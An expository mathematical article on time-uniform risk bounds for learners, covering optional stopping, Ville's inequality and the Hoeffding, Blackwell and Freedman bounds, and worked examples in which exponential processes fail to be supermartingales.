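# Time-uniform bounds on a learner's risk: optional stopping, exponential supermartingales and where they fail

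## A learner's risk and the trouble with a sample size chosen from the data

A risk bound, common in statistical learning theory, is a guarantee about how often a prediction rule will err on new examples. The learner computes it from the examples it already has, and the guarantee fails with probability at most δ, often set to 5%. Most textbook bounds are fixed-time bounds, which require the learner to choose a sample size before seeing any data and apply only at that size. A time-uniform bound holds at every sample size at once, with a single δ covering all of them, so the learner can check the bound as examples come in and stop at any time. Proofs of time-uniform bounds use martingales, which are mathematical models of fair games, and optional stopping, the study of what a player can gain by choosing when to leave such a game.

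### Risk, the past and the deviation process

Take an email filter h that labels each message spam or not spam. Examples Z_1, Z_2, … arrive one at a time, each a message with its correct label, and all are independent draws from one unknown distribution. The loss ℓ(h, Z) is 1 if h mislabels Z and 0 if it does not, which is why the name for it is 0/1 loss. The risk R(h) is the expected loss on a new example, here simply the filter's error probability. The learner does not know the distribution and so cannot compute R(h). It can compute the empirical risk r_t(h), the share of errors among the first t examples. The deviation process adds up the differences between the two:

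M_t(h) = Σ_{i≤t} (R(h) − ℓ(h, Z_i)) = t · (R(h) − r_t(h)).

We write ξ_i(h) for the i-th term of the sum. If the filter's risk is 10%, every correct label adds 0.1 to M_t(h) and every error subtracts 0.9. A large positive M_t(h) means that the filter has made fewer errors than expected, so its observed error rate r_t(h) is below its risk. If M_t(h) is at most u, then R(h) is at most r_t(h) + u/t, so an upper bound on M_t(h) gives an upper bound on the risk.

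A filtration is the growing record of the past, and F_t, the part available after t examples, contains every event whose truth those examples determine. A process is adapted if the first t examples determine its value at time t, and predictable if the first t − 1 already do. For example, the number of errors in the first t examples is adapted, and the number of errors before example t is predictable. A process X_t is a martingale if its expected next value, given the past, equals its present value, E[X_{t+1} | F_t] = X_t, and a supermartingale if that expected value is at most X_t. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) interpret both as a gambler's wealth. A martingale describes wealth in a fair game, and a supermartingale describes wealth in a game that is fair or unfavorable to the gambler.

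For a filter that the learner fixed before seeing any data, M_t(h) is a martingale, and the proof takes one line:

E[M_{t+1}(h) | F_t] = M_t(h) + R(h) − E[ℓ(h, Z_{t+1}) | F_t] = M_t(h).

The last step holds because Z_{t+1} is independent of the past and h does not depend on the data, so the expected loss on the next example is R(h). Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, drop the independence assumption by replacing R(h) at each step with the expected loss given the past, and the sum of deviations stays a martingale.

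The condition on h is much harder to drop. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, unrelated to the text, and no message arrives twice, so that every filter has risk 1/2. After 1,000 messages the learner builds a filter that repeats the recorded label of each message it has stored and calls everything else spam. The filter's empirical risk is 0 and its risk is 1/2, so each of the 1,000 terms in its deviation process is always +1/2, and the process equals 500. In a martingale those terms would have mean zero. The proof fails at its last step because the learner used Z_i to build the filter, so the filter's expected loss on Z_i is no longer its risk. The process is also not adapted, since its value at the tenth message depends on a filter built only after the thousandth.

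Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a small example of the same kind in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With 19 inputs, 19 possible outputs and three observed pairs, 19^16 functions fit the observations perfectly, and at any unobserved input those functions are split evenly among the 19 outputs. A learner that picks one of them at random has zero empirical risk but errs on a new input with probability 18/19.

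### Hoeffding's bound at one sample size

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far M_t(h) strays when both h and t are fixed. The derivation in Alquier's *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) starts from an exponential moment. For 0/1 loss each term ξ_i(h) lies in an interval of length 1, and for independent terms of that kind E[exp(λM_t(h))] ≤ exp(λ²t/8) for every λ > 0. Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative variable reaches c times its mean with probability at most 1/c, then gives

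P(M_t(h) ≥ s) ≤ exp(λ²t/8 − λs).

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4s/t, where it equals exp(−2s²/t). Setting this equal to δ and solving for s yields Hoeffding's bound: with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ r_t(h) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2t)).

At δ = 5% and t = 1,000 the margin is 3.9 percentage points. If a filter that the learner fixed in advance mislabels 100 of 1,000 messages, the learner can state with 95% confidence that its risk is at most 13.9%. The corresponding bound on the deviation process M_1000(h) is 38.7. The memorising filter reaches 500, which does not contradict the inequality because the inequality applies only to filters fixed in advance.

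In this proof, the sample size t sets both the number of terms in the sum and the best value of the scale λ. At δ = 5%, this value is √(8 ln 20 / t), which is 0.155 for 1,000 examples and 0.0155 for 100,000.

### Stopping when the numbers look good

Few learners fix a sample size in advance and keep to it. A more natural rule is to collect examples until the result is good enough. Such a rule defines a stopping time τ, a random time at which the learner can decide to stop using only the examples seen so far. For example, the first t at which the bound falls below 50% is a stopping time, but the t up to 10,000 with the lowest empirical risk is not, because identifying it requires knowing later examples.

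The labels are still coin flips, but h is now an ordinary filter that the learner fixed in advance, so M_t(h) is a martingale and Hoeffding's bound holds at each fixed t. The learner checks the 5% bound after each message and stops once it certifies that h beats guessing, that is, once r_t(h) + √(ln 20 / (2t)) < 1/2. Any such certificate is false, because R(h) is exactly 1/2. The stopping condition is equivalent to M_t(h) > √(t ln 20 / 2). After doubling both sides, the learner stops when 2M_t(h), a random walk with fair steps of +1 and −1, exceeds √(2t ln 20). *Sequential Nonparametric Testing with the Law of the Iterated Logarithm* (Balsubramani and Ramdas, 2015) prints half this threshold for its ±1 coin, which is correct for steps of range 1 but too low for ±1 steps, whose range is 2.

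The law of the iterated logarithm determines how far the walk wanders. If S_t is the sum of t fair ±1 steps, then with probability 1

limsup S_t / √(2t ln ln t) = 1 as t → ∞.

The walk rises above 99% of the curve √(2t ln ln t) infinitely often, and above 101% of it only finitely many times. *Mathematical Foundations of Probability Theory* (2018) credits this law to Khintchine and Lévy for binary steps and to Kolmogorov and Cantelli for independent variables in general. The learner's line has the constant ln 20 where the curve has ln ln t, which grows without limit and passes ln 20 at t = e^20, about 485 million. After that the curve stays above the line, and the ratio between them grows without limit. The walk must therefore cross the line at some point, with probability 1, and the learner will certify a worthless filter. The published bound then fails with probability 1, although it fails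 with probability at most 5% at any single sample size fixed in advance. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) makes the same point about online experiments, where a user who stops the first time a p-value drops to its threshold has a false-positive rate of 100%.

The statistician I. J. Good thought that anyone with a finite amount of data should worry very little about this. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) quotes his remark that "the iterated logarithm increases with fabulous slowness". Good reckoned that one would have to sample for billions of years to be reasonably sure of a three-sigma result. The wait is even longer for filters with low risk. When R(h) = p, the curve becomes √(2p(1 − p)t ln ln t), and at p = 10% it overtakes Hoeffding's line only when t has nearly 1,800 digits.

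Good's argument is sound for the strict thresholds of physics, but repeated testing crosses a 5% threshold by chance much sooner. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how often a researcher who runs an ordinary two-sided 5% test after every new observation would get a significant result when no effect exists. The blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (Statistics in Seattle, 2014) repeated their fair-coin calculation with 10,000 simulated runs and got false-positive rates of 17% within 50 tosses, 23% within 100 and 26% within 150. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) tabulated the rates for normally distributed data, and *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) put the rates for coin tosses and normally distributed data side by side.

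| Number of 5% tests on accumulating data | False positives, normal data (Pocock) | False positives, fair coin (Ludbrook) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 19% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 25% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 53% | |
| no limit | 100% | |

The coin column, the one that matches 0/1 loss, starts lower because a short run of tosses cannot produce a significant result. Even five identical tosses in a row have probability 1/16. The column then climbs too. Checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data is also common. Ramdas and colleagues trace complaints about it back to Feller, who saw it in research on extra-sensory perception in 1940, and they cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to doing it.

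These rates do not carry over directly to Hoeffding's bound, which is looser than an exact test. For the coin-flip filter, the bound's 5% line lies 2.45 standard deviations out, and the chance of crossing it at any one large sample size is about 0.7%. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* lists 1.58% per test, or 2.41 standard deviations, as the level at which five equally spaced two-sided tests have a joint error of 5%. A learner that checks Hoeffding's bound only at five equally spaced sizes therefore stays within its 5%, but a learner that checks after every example, with no limit, does not.

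### Why adding up the failure probabilities costs too much

Fixing this requires changing the order of the quantifiers. A fixed-time bound says "for every t, with probability 1 − δ, the bound holds at t", whereas a time-uniform bound says "with probability 1 − δ, for every t, the bound holds at t". Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, prove that the second form is equivalent to validity at every stopping time, and even at every random time, so it also applies when the learner picks the sample size that looks best in hindsight.

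A union bound gets there with no new ideas. Give sample size t its own failure probability δ/(t(t + 1)). These numbers add up to δ over all t, and the probability that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ r_t(h) + √(ln(t(t + 1)/δ) / (2t)) for all t at once.

This time-uniform bound is valid, so the learner with the worthless filter could use it safely, but it is wider than necessary. At δ = 5% and t = 1,000, its margin is 9.2 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for Hoeffding's bound, and at a million examples it is 3.2 times as wide as Hoeffding's. The margin shrinks like √(ln t / t), while the law of the iterated logarithm requires only √(ln ln t / t).

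The union bound is wasteful because it treats neighbouring sample sizes as separate chances to fail. M_1000(h) and M_1001(h) differ by less than 1 when the line is near 39, so a walk that is over the line at one size is almost always over it, or very close to it, at the other. The union bound still counts the full failure probability at both. Even with only ten looks, a union bound sets each test's level at 0.5%, whereas McPherson's 1974 table, which Gluud and Thorlund describe in the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (2025), gives 1.07%. Howard and colleagues give a bound that takes the dependence into account. Scaled to 0/1 loss, its margin is 6.5 points at 1,000 examples and 0.22 at a million, where the union bound's is 0.39. It also limits the error in both directions, while the union bound above limits it in only one.

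### Time, scale and hypothesis

Hoeffding's proof requires the learner to fix a time (the sample size at which it stops), a scale and a hypothesis in advance, but in practice it would like to choose all three after seeing the data. Ville's inequality extends Markov's inequality to all times at once, so it covers any choice of time when applied to a nonnegative supermartingale. M_t(h) is a martingale but can be negative, so using Ville's inequality requires finding an exponential function of it that is a supermartingale.

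If the stopping time is not known in advance, it is unclear whether to set the scale λ to 0.155 or 0.0155. Choosing whichever value gives the better bound after seeing the data amounts to taking a maximum over many exponential processes, which in general is not a supermartingale even when each process is.

For a finite list of filters drawn up before seeing the data, a union bound works again. Alquier shows that with N filters on the list, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(N/δ), and the bound holds for whichever filter the learner picks. For 1,000 filters and 1,000 messages, the margin rises from 3.9 to 7.0 points. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to infinite families by adding a term that grows with how far the learner's final distribution over hypotheses has moved from one fixed in advance. The memorising filter shows the limit of this approach. Given the thousand texts, a list with one memoriser for every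 possible labelling has 2^1000 entries and the margin is 59 points, so the bound guarantees only that a filter with no errors on the sample has a risk of at most 59%.

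## Optional stopping and Ville's inequality

The optional stopping theorem gives conditions under which a player in a fair game cannot change the average result by choosing when to leave. If X_t is a martingale and τ is a stopping time, then E[X_τ] = E[X_0] under these conditions. For a supermartingale, E[X_τ] ≤ E[X_0]. Both can fail when τ is unrestricted, as they do when a learner waits for a good-looking bound. If a supermartingale is nonnegative, E[X_τ] ≤ E[X_0] holds for every stopping time, and Ville's inequality follows in a few lines.

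### Stopping a general martingale

Write τ∧t for the smaller of τ and t. The stopped process X_{τ∧t} follows X up to time τ and stays put afterwards:

X_{τ∧t} = X_0 + Σ_{k≤t} 1{τ ≥ k} · (X_k − X_{k−1}).

The factor 1{τ ≥ k} is 1 if the player plays round k and 0 otherwise. The player decides whether to play round k before seeing its outcome, so the first k − 1 rounds determine this factor. Given the past, the k-th term therefore has mean zero if X is a martingale and at most zero if X is a supermartingale. The stopped process is then also a martingale or supermartingale, and its mean at every fixed t is E[X_0] in the first case and at most E[X_0] in the second.

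If τ never exceeds a fixed number n, X_{τ∧n} equals X_τ and the theorem follows at once. For an unbounded τ, the proof lets t go to infinity, and the mean of the limit can differ from the limit of the means. Either of two further conditions prevents this. One is that E[τ] is finite and the expected size of the next step, given the past, never exceeds a constant. The other is that the stopped process stays between −c and c for some constant c.

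The doubling gambler violates all of these conditions. This gambler bets $1 on a fair coin, doubles the stake after each loss and leaves at the first win. After n losses in a row, the gambler is down 2^n − 1 dollars and the next stake is 2^n dollars, so the first win always leaves a profit of $1. A win comes eventually with probability 1, so the average profit is $1 even though every bet is fair. The expected number of bets is only 2, but the stakes and the losses along the way are unbounded. After any fixed number of rounds, the average profit is still zero. After ten rounds, for example, the gambler is $1 up with probability 1023/1024 and $1,023 down with probability 1/1024. With more rounds the loss becomes larger and less likely, and in the limit it has probability zero and no longer contributes to the average.

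The learner with the worthless coin-flip filter fails the conditions in another way. Its deviation process M_t starts at 0 and moves by 1/2 at each message, so its steps are bounded. The learner stops when M_t exceeds √(t ln 20 / 2), so M_τ is always positive. If E[τ] were finite, the theorem would imply that M_τ has mean zero. Hence E[τ] is infinite, even though the learner certifies the filter with probability 1.

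### Supermartingales that cannot go below zero

Let X_t be a nonnegative supermartingale. Then

E[X_τ] ≤ E[X_0] for every stopping time τ, even one that may be infinite.

If τ is infinite, X_τ means the limit of X_t, which exists with probability 1 by Doob's convergence theorem. The stopped process satisfies E[X_{τ∧t}] ≤ E[X_0] at every fixed t, and X_{τ∧t} tends to X_τ as t grows. By Fatou's lemma, the mean of a limit of nonnegative variables is at most the lower limit of their means, so E[X_τ] ≤ liminf E[X_{τ∧t}] ≤ E[X_0].

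Fatou's lemma requires nonnegativity, which in the casino means that the gambler cannot borrow. Suppose a gambler brings $1,023, bets $1, doubles the bet after each loss and stops at the first win. The money covers ten bets, so the gambler ends with $1,024 with probability 1,023/1,024 and with nothing otherwise. The expected final amount is $1,023, the same as the starting amount.

The inequality can be strict even for a martingale. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets everything on every toss of a fair coin. After t tosses the fortune X_t is 2^t dollars with probability 2^−t and zero otherwise, so its mean is $1 at every fixed t. A gambler who never stops loses everything with probability 1, so X_∞ = 0 and E[X_∞] = 0.

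### Ville's inequality

Suppose a nonnegative supermartingale starts with E[X_0] ≤ 1. Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever becomes large:

P(X_t ≥ 1/δ for some t) ≤ δ.

To prove the inequality, let τ be the first time at which X_t ≥ 1/δ, with τ = ∞ if that never happens. This is a stopping time because whether the process has reached 1/δ by time t depends only on the data seen up to t. When τ is finite, X_τ ≥ 1/δ, so E[X_τ] ≥ P(τ < ∞)/δ. By optional stopping, E[X_τ] ≤ 1. Therefore P(τ < ∞) ≤ δ.

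For a nonnegative supermartingale X that starts at 1, Markov's inequality gives a probability of at most δ that X is at least 1/δ at a single time t. Ville's inequality gives the same bound on the probability that X ever reaches 1/δ. For example, a casino gambler who starts with $1 and cannot borrow has at most a 5% chance of ever holding $20, whatever the betting system and however long they play. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales*, prove the inequality without evaluating X at a stopping time that may be infinite. They let τ be the first time X reaches 1/δ, apply Markov's inequality to X at time τ∧m to get P(τ ≤ m) ≤ δ, and then let m grow. They trace the result to Jean Ville's work of 1939. Many authors credit it to Joseph Doob, though Doob repeatedly acknowledged Ville's priority.

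Ville's inequality can be loose because the process may jump past $1/\delta$ instead of landing on it, or because it may keep some value on paths that never reach $1/\delta$. Neither happens when $1/\delta = 2^k$ and the process is the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets everything on each fair coin flip. This gambler reaches $2^k$ with probability exactly $2^{-k}$, so the inequality cannot be improved in general.

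Ville's inequality also has a conditional version, which applies to a learner partway through its data. Given everything up to time s, the chance that X ever reaches X_s/δ from then on is at most δ (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2020, *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales*). If the process stands at 0.1 after 1,000 examples, its chance of later reaching 20 is at most 0.1/20, or 0.5%.

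### A line the deviation process rarely crosses

To use Ville's inequality, the learner has to turn M_t into something nonnegative. Fix a filter h and leave it out of the notation. For a scale λ > 0, the exponential process is

X_t = exp(λM_t − λ²V_t/2).

The variance process V_t is an accumulated quantity that offsets the growth of exp(λM_t). Assume for now that X_t is a supermartingale; the next section gives the conditions. For 0/1 loss, V_t = t/4 is a valid choice, since the exponential moment behind Hoeffding's bound keeps the expected growth factor of X_t at each example at 1 or less. At t = 0 the process equals 1. By Ville's inequality it stays below 1/δ forever with probability at least 1 − δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

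M_t ≤ ln(1/δ)/λ + λV_t/2 for all t at once.

Plotted against V_t, the right-hand side is a straight line. With V_t = t/4, dividing by t turns it into a risk bound for every sample size:

R(h) ≤ r_t(h) + ln(1/δ)/(λt) + λ/8.

Suppose the learner picks one sample size m to focus on and sets λ = √(8 ln(1/δ)/m), the value that was best in Hoeffding's proof. At t = m, the intercept ln(1/δ)/λ and the accumulated slope λm/8 are equal, and their sum is √(m ln(1/δ)/2), which is Hoeffding's bound on M_m. For m = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the line is M_t ≤ 19.35 + 0.01935t. At the thousandth example the bound is 38.7, the same as before, but the guarantee now also covers every other sample size.

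In 1997, David Blackwell proved that if a martingale M_t starts at zero and has steps between −1 and 1, the probability that it ever reaches the line a + bt is at most exp(−2ab). Howard and colleagues point out that this result contains Hoeffding's inequality. Setting a = x/2 and b = x/(2m) makes the line pass through x at time m, and the bound becomes exp(−x²/(2m)), which is Hoeffding's bound on the probability that M_m ≥ x. Blackwell's result gives the same bound on the probability of reaching the line at any time. It also doesn't require independent steps, although Hoeffding had already noted that independence could be dropped.

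The table compares the margins, in percentage points, that a learner adds to its empirical risk at δ = 5%. The union bound is the one from the previous section.

| Examples t | Hoeffding, valid at this t only | Line with m = 1,000, valid at all t | Union bound, valid at all t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 | 21.3 | 24.7 |
| 500 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 12.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| 2,000 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
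| 10,000 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The line's margin is 6% wider at half or twice the chosen sample size than it would be if λ were chosen for that size, 25% wider at a quarter or four times, and 74% wider at a tenth or ten times. It is narrower than the union bound from 75 examples to about 29,000. However large t gets, the margin never falls below λ/8, which is 1.9 points here. Removing that floor requires more than one value of λ.

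The match at m is exact because each of the lines above touches the curve of Hoeffding's fixed-time bounds on M_t, √(t ln(1/δ)/2), at its own m and lies above it everywhere else. Howard and colleagues show that this is general. The probability that the process ever crosses any given tangent to the curve of fixed-time bounds is at most δ, and the curve is the lower edge of these tangents. This guarantee does not extend to the curve itself, which the coin-flip filter's deviation process crosses with probability 1.

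At t = m, the uniform bound is as tight as Hoeffding's bound but looser than an exact test for a single look. For the coin-flip filter, the chance that M_t is above the line at some t is far closer to 5% than the 0.7% noted earlier for Hoeffding's bound at one large sample size, and by a limit theorem in the same paper it tends to exactly 5% as m grows. The line uses the slack that Hoeffding's bound leaves. A learner that looked only once, at 1,000 examples, could use an exact binomial test instead and would need a margin of about 2.6 points to rule out guessing, which is 1.3 points less than the line requires.

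### Freedman's variance budget

In 1975 David Freedman had already proved a bound that covers many times at once, but only up to a limit. It applies to a martingale with steps of size at most 1, and it measures time by the conditional variance, here the sum of each step's variance given the past. For any level x and budget v,

P(M_t ≥ x for some t with V_t ≤ v) ≤ (v/(x + v))^(x+v) · e^x.

The proof can also use Ville's inequality. For steps of this kind, exp(λM_t − ψ(λ)V_t) with ψ(λ) = e^λ − λ − 1 is a supermartingale. At any time when M_t ≥ x and V_t ≤ v, this process is at least exp(λx − ψ(λ)v), so the chance that such a time occurs is at most exp(ψ(λ)v − λx). Setting λ = ln(1 + x/v) minimizes this bound and gives Freedman's expression.

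Measuring time by variance gives a tighter bound for filters with low risk. A filter with 10% risk has a variance of 0.09 per example, compared with the 0.25 used in Hoeffding's bound, so its total variance over 1,000 examples is 90. At δ = 5%, this lowers the level x from Hoeffding's 38.7 to Freedman's 24.2, and the margin at 1,000 examples from 3.9 to 2.4 percentage points. The learner cannot use the tighter bound directly, because the variance R(h)(1 − R(h)) depends on the risk it is trying to bound.

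Replacing V_t by its maximum v gives a flat ceiling at x, which is higher than necessary early on and no longer applies once V_t exceeds v. Keeping V_t in the exponent gives a sloping line with the same failure probability. For the filter above, the line is M_t ≤ 12.6 + 0.129V_t. It meets the flat ceiling of 24.2 at V_t = 90, lies below it before then, and still holds afterwards. With the cruder V_t = t/4, the flat ceiling at 500 examples is 38.7 and the line is at 29.0. Freedman's inequality therefore follows from the line-crossing bound, as Howard and colleagues prove for a wide class of exponential processes.

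### Probabilities, expectations and times that peek ahead

Ville's inequality and optional stopping give three easily confused kinds of guarantee. A time-uniform probability bound limits the chance that M_t is above its line at some time t. A probability bound at stopping times limits the chance that M_τ is above its line when the learner stops, for every stopping rule. An expectation bound is E[X_τ] ≤ 1 for every stopping rule, where X is the exponential process.

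The two probability bounds are equivalent. If the line holds at all t with probability 1 − δ, it holds with at least that probability at whichever t the learner stops. For the converse, let τ be the first time the line fails. If the line ever fails, it fails at τ, so a guarantee for this one stopping time covers all t. Since the line may never fail, τ may be infinite. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) handles this by stopping at τ or at time n, whichever comes first, and then letting n grow.

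The learner could never use the stopping time in this argument, because recognising the first failure of the bound requires knowing R(h). It is still a stopping time, since R(h) is a fixed number and the examples so far determine everything else. A guarantee for every stopping time therefore holds even against an opponent who knows the true risk and stops the learner as soon as its bound is false.

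Such bounds can also determine when to stop training. *Stopping Rules for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences* (2025) uses an inequality that holds at all steps simultaneously to derive stopping rules for stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small noisy steps.

Because the bound holds at all times simultaneously, it also holds at random times that are not stopping times. Ramdas and colleagues give the example of a researcher who stops at time τ and then asks what the estimate was at time τ/2. The bound at τ/2 is still valid, even though nobody could have known then that it was the halfway point.

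The learner can even keep the smallest risk bound it has seen so far and quote it forever, because if all the bounds hold simultaneously, so does the smallest. Howard and colleagues warn in their paper on confidence sequences that this practice assumes the risk stays constant. If the stream of examples drifts, for instance because spammers change their wording, an old bound may not hold for the current risk. With two-sided intervals, this problem can become visible, because the intersection of old and new intervals may be empty.

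The expectation bound does not extend to random times that depend on the future. For the gambler who starts with $1 and stakes everything on each toss, let T be the last moment before the first loss. T is not a stopping time, because identifying it requires the result of the next toss. At T the gambler holds 2^k dollars with probability 2^−(k+1), for k = 0, 1, 2, …. Each k adds 2^k · 2^−(k+1) = 1/2 to the mean, so E[X_T] is infinite, while the mean at any stopping time is at most 1. The probability bound still holds at T, since the chance of holding at least 2^k dollars is 2^−k, which equals the bound in Ville's inequality.

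In this example X_T is the largest value the process ever takes, and that is the general picture. Ramdas and colleagues prove that E[X_T] ≤ 1 holds for all random times exactly when E[sup X_t] ≤ 1, because some random time always comes as close as one likes to the supremum. A process that starts at 1 meets this condition only if it never rises above 1. What remains true for every nonnegative supermartingale with E[X_0] ≤ 1 is a weaker bound on the square root,

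E[max(1, sup √X_t)] ≤ 2.

If X_t is a nonnegative supermartingale starting at 1, the expected supremum of √X_t is at most 2. By Ville's inequality, the supremum reaches u with probability at most 1/u². Integrating this bound over u from 1 upwards gives 1, which is added to the starting value of 1. For a gambler who stakes everything on a fair coin each round, the expected supremum is about 1.7.

The expectation bound therefore implies the probability bound, but the converse is false. If E[X_τ] ≤ 1 for every stopping time, Markov's inequality gives the probability bound at every stopping time, and hence at all times. The running maximum of X_t first reaches 1/δ when X_t does, so it satisfies the same probability bound, but the all-in gambler's running maximum at the moment of ruin has infinite mean. A learner may report its smallest risk bound so far, but it may not use the highest value so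 far of its exponential process in place of the current value. This matters when the learner averages processes over many hypotheses. An average of processes that each satisfy the expectation bound also satisfies it, but an average of their running maxima can violate even the probability bound.

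## When the exponential process is a supermartingale

The line-crossing bound assumes that exp(λM_t − λ²V_t/2) is a supermartingale. Whether it is one depends on the increments ξ_t of the deviation process and on the variance process V_t that the learner subtracts. If V_t is too small, the bound can be false, and if it is too large, the bound is wider than necessary.

### A test for one example at a time

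Let v_t = V_t − V_{t−1} be the amount that example t adds to the variance process. Then

X_t = X_{t−1} · exp(λξ_t − λ²v_t/2).

The first t − 1 examples determine X_{t−1}, which is positive, so X_t is a supermartingale exactly when

E[exp(λξ_t − λ²v_t/2) | F_{t−1}] ≤ 1 for every t.

This is the expected one-step factor. Increasing v_t lowers it, so a process that passes the test still passes with a larger V_t.

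Let σ_t² = E[ξ_t² | F_{t−1}]. If the process uses the conditional variance, example t adds v_t = σ_t² to the variance term. The past determines σ_t², so we can take it out of the expectation, and the supermartingale condition becomes E[exp(λξ_t) | F_{t−1}] ≤ exp(λ²σ_t²/2). The realised variance instead adds v_t = ξ_t², which depends on example t and so must stay inside the expectation.

For small λ the expected one-step factor is 1 + λ²(σ_t² − E[v_t | F_{t−1}])/2, plus terms of order λ³. For the process to be a supermartingale, V_t must therefore grow, on average, at least as fast as the conditional variance. The conditional and realised variances both grow at exactly this rate on average, so whether they give a supermartingale depends on the terms of order λ³.

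An upper bound on the learner's risk requires the test only for λ > 0, and several of the conditions below hold only for these λ.

### Gaussian, bounded and symmetric increments

The coefficient λ²/2 comes from the normal distribution. If ξ_t is normal given the past, with mean zero and variance σ_t², then E[exp(λξ_t) | F_{t−1}] = exp(λ²σ_t²/2), so X_t is a martingale when v_t = σ_t². An increment is conditionally sub-Gaussian with parameter σ_t if the same relation holds with ≤ for every real λ. This is the condition for X_t to be a supermartingale for every real λ with v_t = σ_t².

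Bounded increments are sub-Gaussian. Let K(λ) = ln E[exp(λξ_t) | F_{t−1}]. Then K(0) = 0, and K′(0) = 0 because ξ_t has mean zero. K″(λ) is the variance ξ_t would have if we multiplied each outcome's probability by exp(λξ_t) and rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, ξ_t lies in an interval of length 1, and no distribution on such an interval has a variance above 1/4. So K″(λ) ≤ 1/4, and integrating twice gives K(λ) ≤ λ²/8. This justifies Hoeffding's choice, v_t = 1/4.

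For 0/1 loss the same argument gives more. The increment is R with probability 1 − R, when the classifier is right, and R − 1 with probability R, when it is wrong. Reweighting with λ > 0 makes correct answers more likely. If R ≤ 1/2, they already have probability at least 1/2, so reweighting only reduces the variance from its initial value R(1 − R). The conditional variance then passes the test for every λ > 0. If R > 1/2, the reweighted variance first rises to 1/4 and only then falls, and R(1 − R) is too small. The smallest constant that works for every λ is

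v_t = (2R − 1) / (2 ln(R/(1 − R))),

which follows from an inequality that Kearns and Saul published in 1998. At R = 0.9 it equals 0.182, about twice the variance of 0.09. Howard and colleagues extend this to any increment confined to an interval, whose endpoints may change from step to step as long as the past determines them.

Symmetric increments pass with the realised variance, as de la Peña proved in 1999. If ξ_t and −ξ_t have the same distribution given the past, the learner can average the factor over the two signs of a value x:

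½ exp(λx − λ²x²/2) + ½ exp(−λx − λ²x²/2) = exp(−λ²x²/2) · cosh(λx) ≤ 1.

The last step uses cosh y ≤ exp(y²/2), which follows from comparing the two power series term by term. The proof does not use the mean or variance of ξ_t, so it covers even the Cauchy distribution, which has neither. However, a classifier's deviation process is rarely symmetric, and for 0/1 loss it is symmetric only at R = 1/2.

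### Two classifiers that break the test

A classifier with error rate 0.1 and one with error rate 0.9, such as one that guesses at random among ten labels, both have a conditional variance of 0.09 per example, but their increments ξ_t are mirror images. At error rate 0.1, ξ_t is 0.1 with probability 0.9 and −0.9 with probability 0.1. At error rate 0.9, it is 0.9 with probability 0.1 and −0.1 with probability 0.9.

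With the conditional variance and λ = 3, the expected one-step factors are

- error rate 0.1: (0.9e^0.3 + 0.1e^−2.7) · e^−0.405 = 0.81,
- error rate 0.9: (0.1e^2.7 + 0.9e^−0.3) · e^−0.405 = 1.44.

X_t is thus not a supermartingale for the bad classifier, and the bound built on it fails too often. If it were one, Ville's inequality would limit the chance of X_t ever reaching 20 to δ = 5%. But if the bad classifier gets at least two of its first four answers right, X_4 is at least e^3.18, about 24. This happens with probability 5.2%, and the chance that X_t has reached 20 by the seventeenth example is 8.4%.

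With the realised variance and λ = 10, the supermartingale property fails for the good classifier instead. At error rate 0.1, each correct answer multiplies X_t by e^(1 − 0.5) = 1.65, and an error brings it almost to zero. The expected factor is 0.9 · 1.65 = 1.48, which is above 1. The first six answers are all correct with probability 0.9⁶ = 53%, which takes X_t to e³ = 20.1, past the threshold of 20 for a 5% failure rate. The bound therefore fails more than half the time. At error rate 0.9 the expected factor is 0.20, so X_t is a supermartingale.

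Skewness explains the pattern. The third moment of the increment is E[ξ_t³] = R(1 − R)(2R − 1), which is −0.072 at error rate 0.1 and +0.072 at error rate 0.9. For small λ, the expected one-step factor is approximately

- 1 + λ³E[ξ_t³]/6 with the conditional variance,
- 1 − λ³E[ξ_t³]/3 with the realised variance.

The bad classifier's process mostly drifts down, with occasional upward jumps of 0.9. The conditional variance grows by the same amount with each example, which is too little to offset a jump when it happens. The good classifier's process rises slowly until an error makes it drop by 0.9. Before the first drop, the realised variance includes only steps of 0.1, so after six correct answers it is 0.06, while the conditional variance is 0.54.

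A smaller λ does not help. At error rate 0.9, the process that uses the conditional variance is not a supermartingale for any λ between 0 and about 17. At error rate 0.1, the process that uses the realised variance is not a supermartingale for any λ between 0 and about 19.

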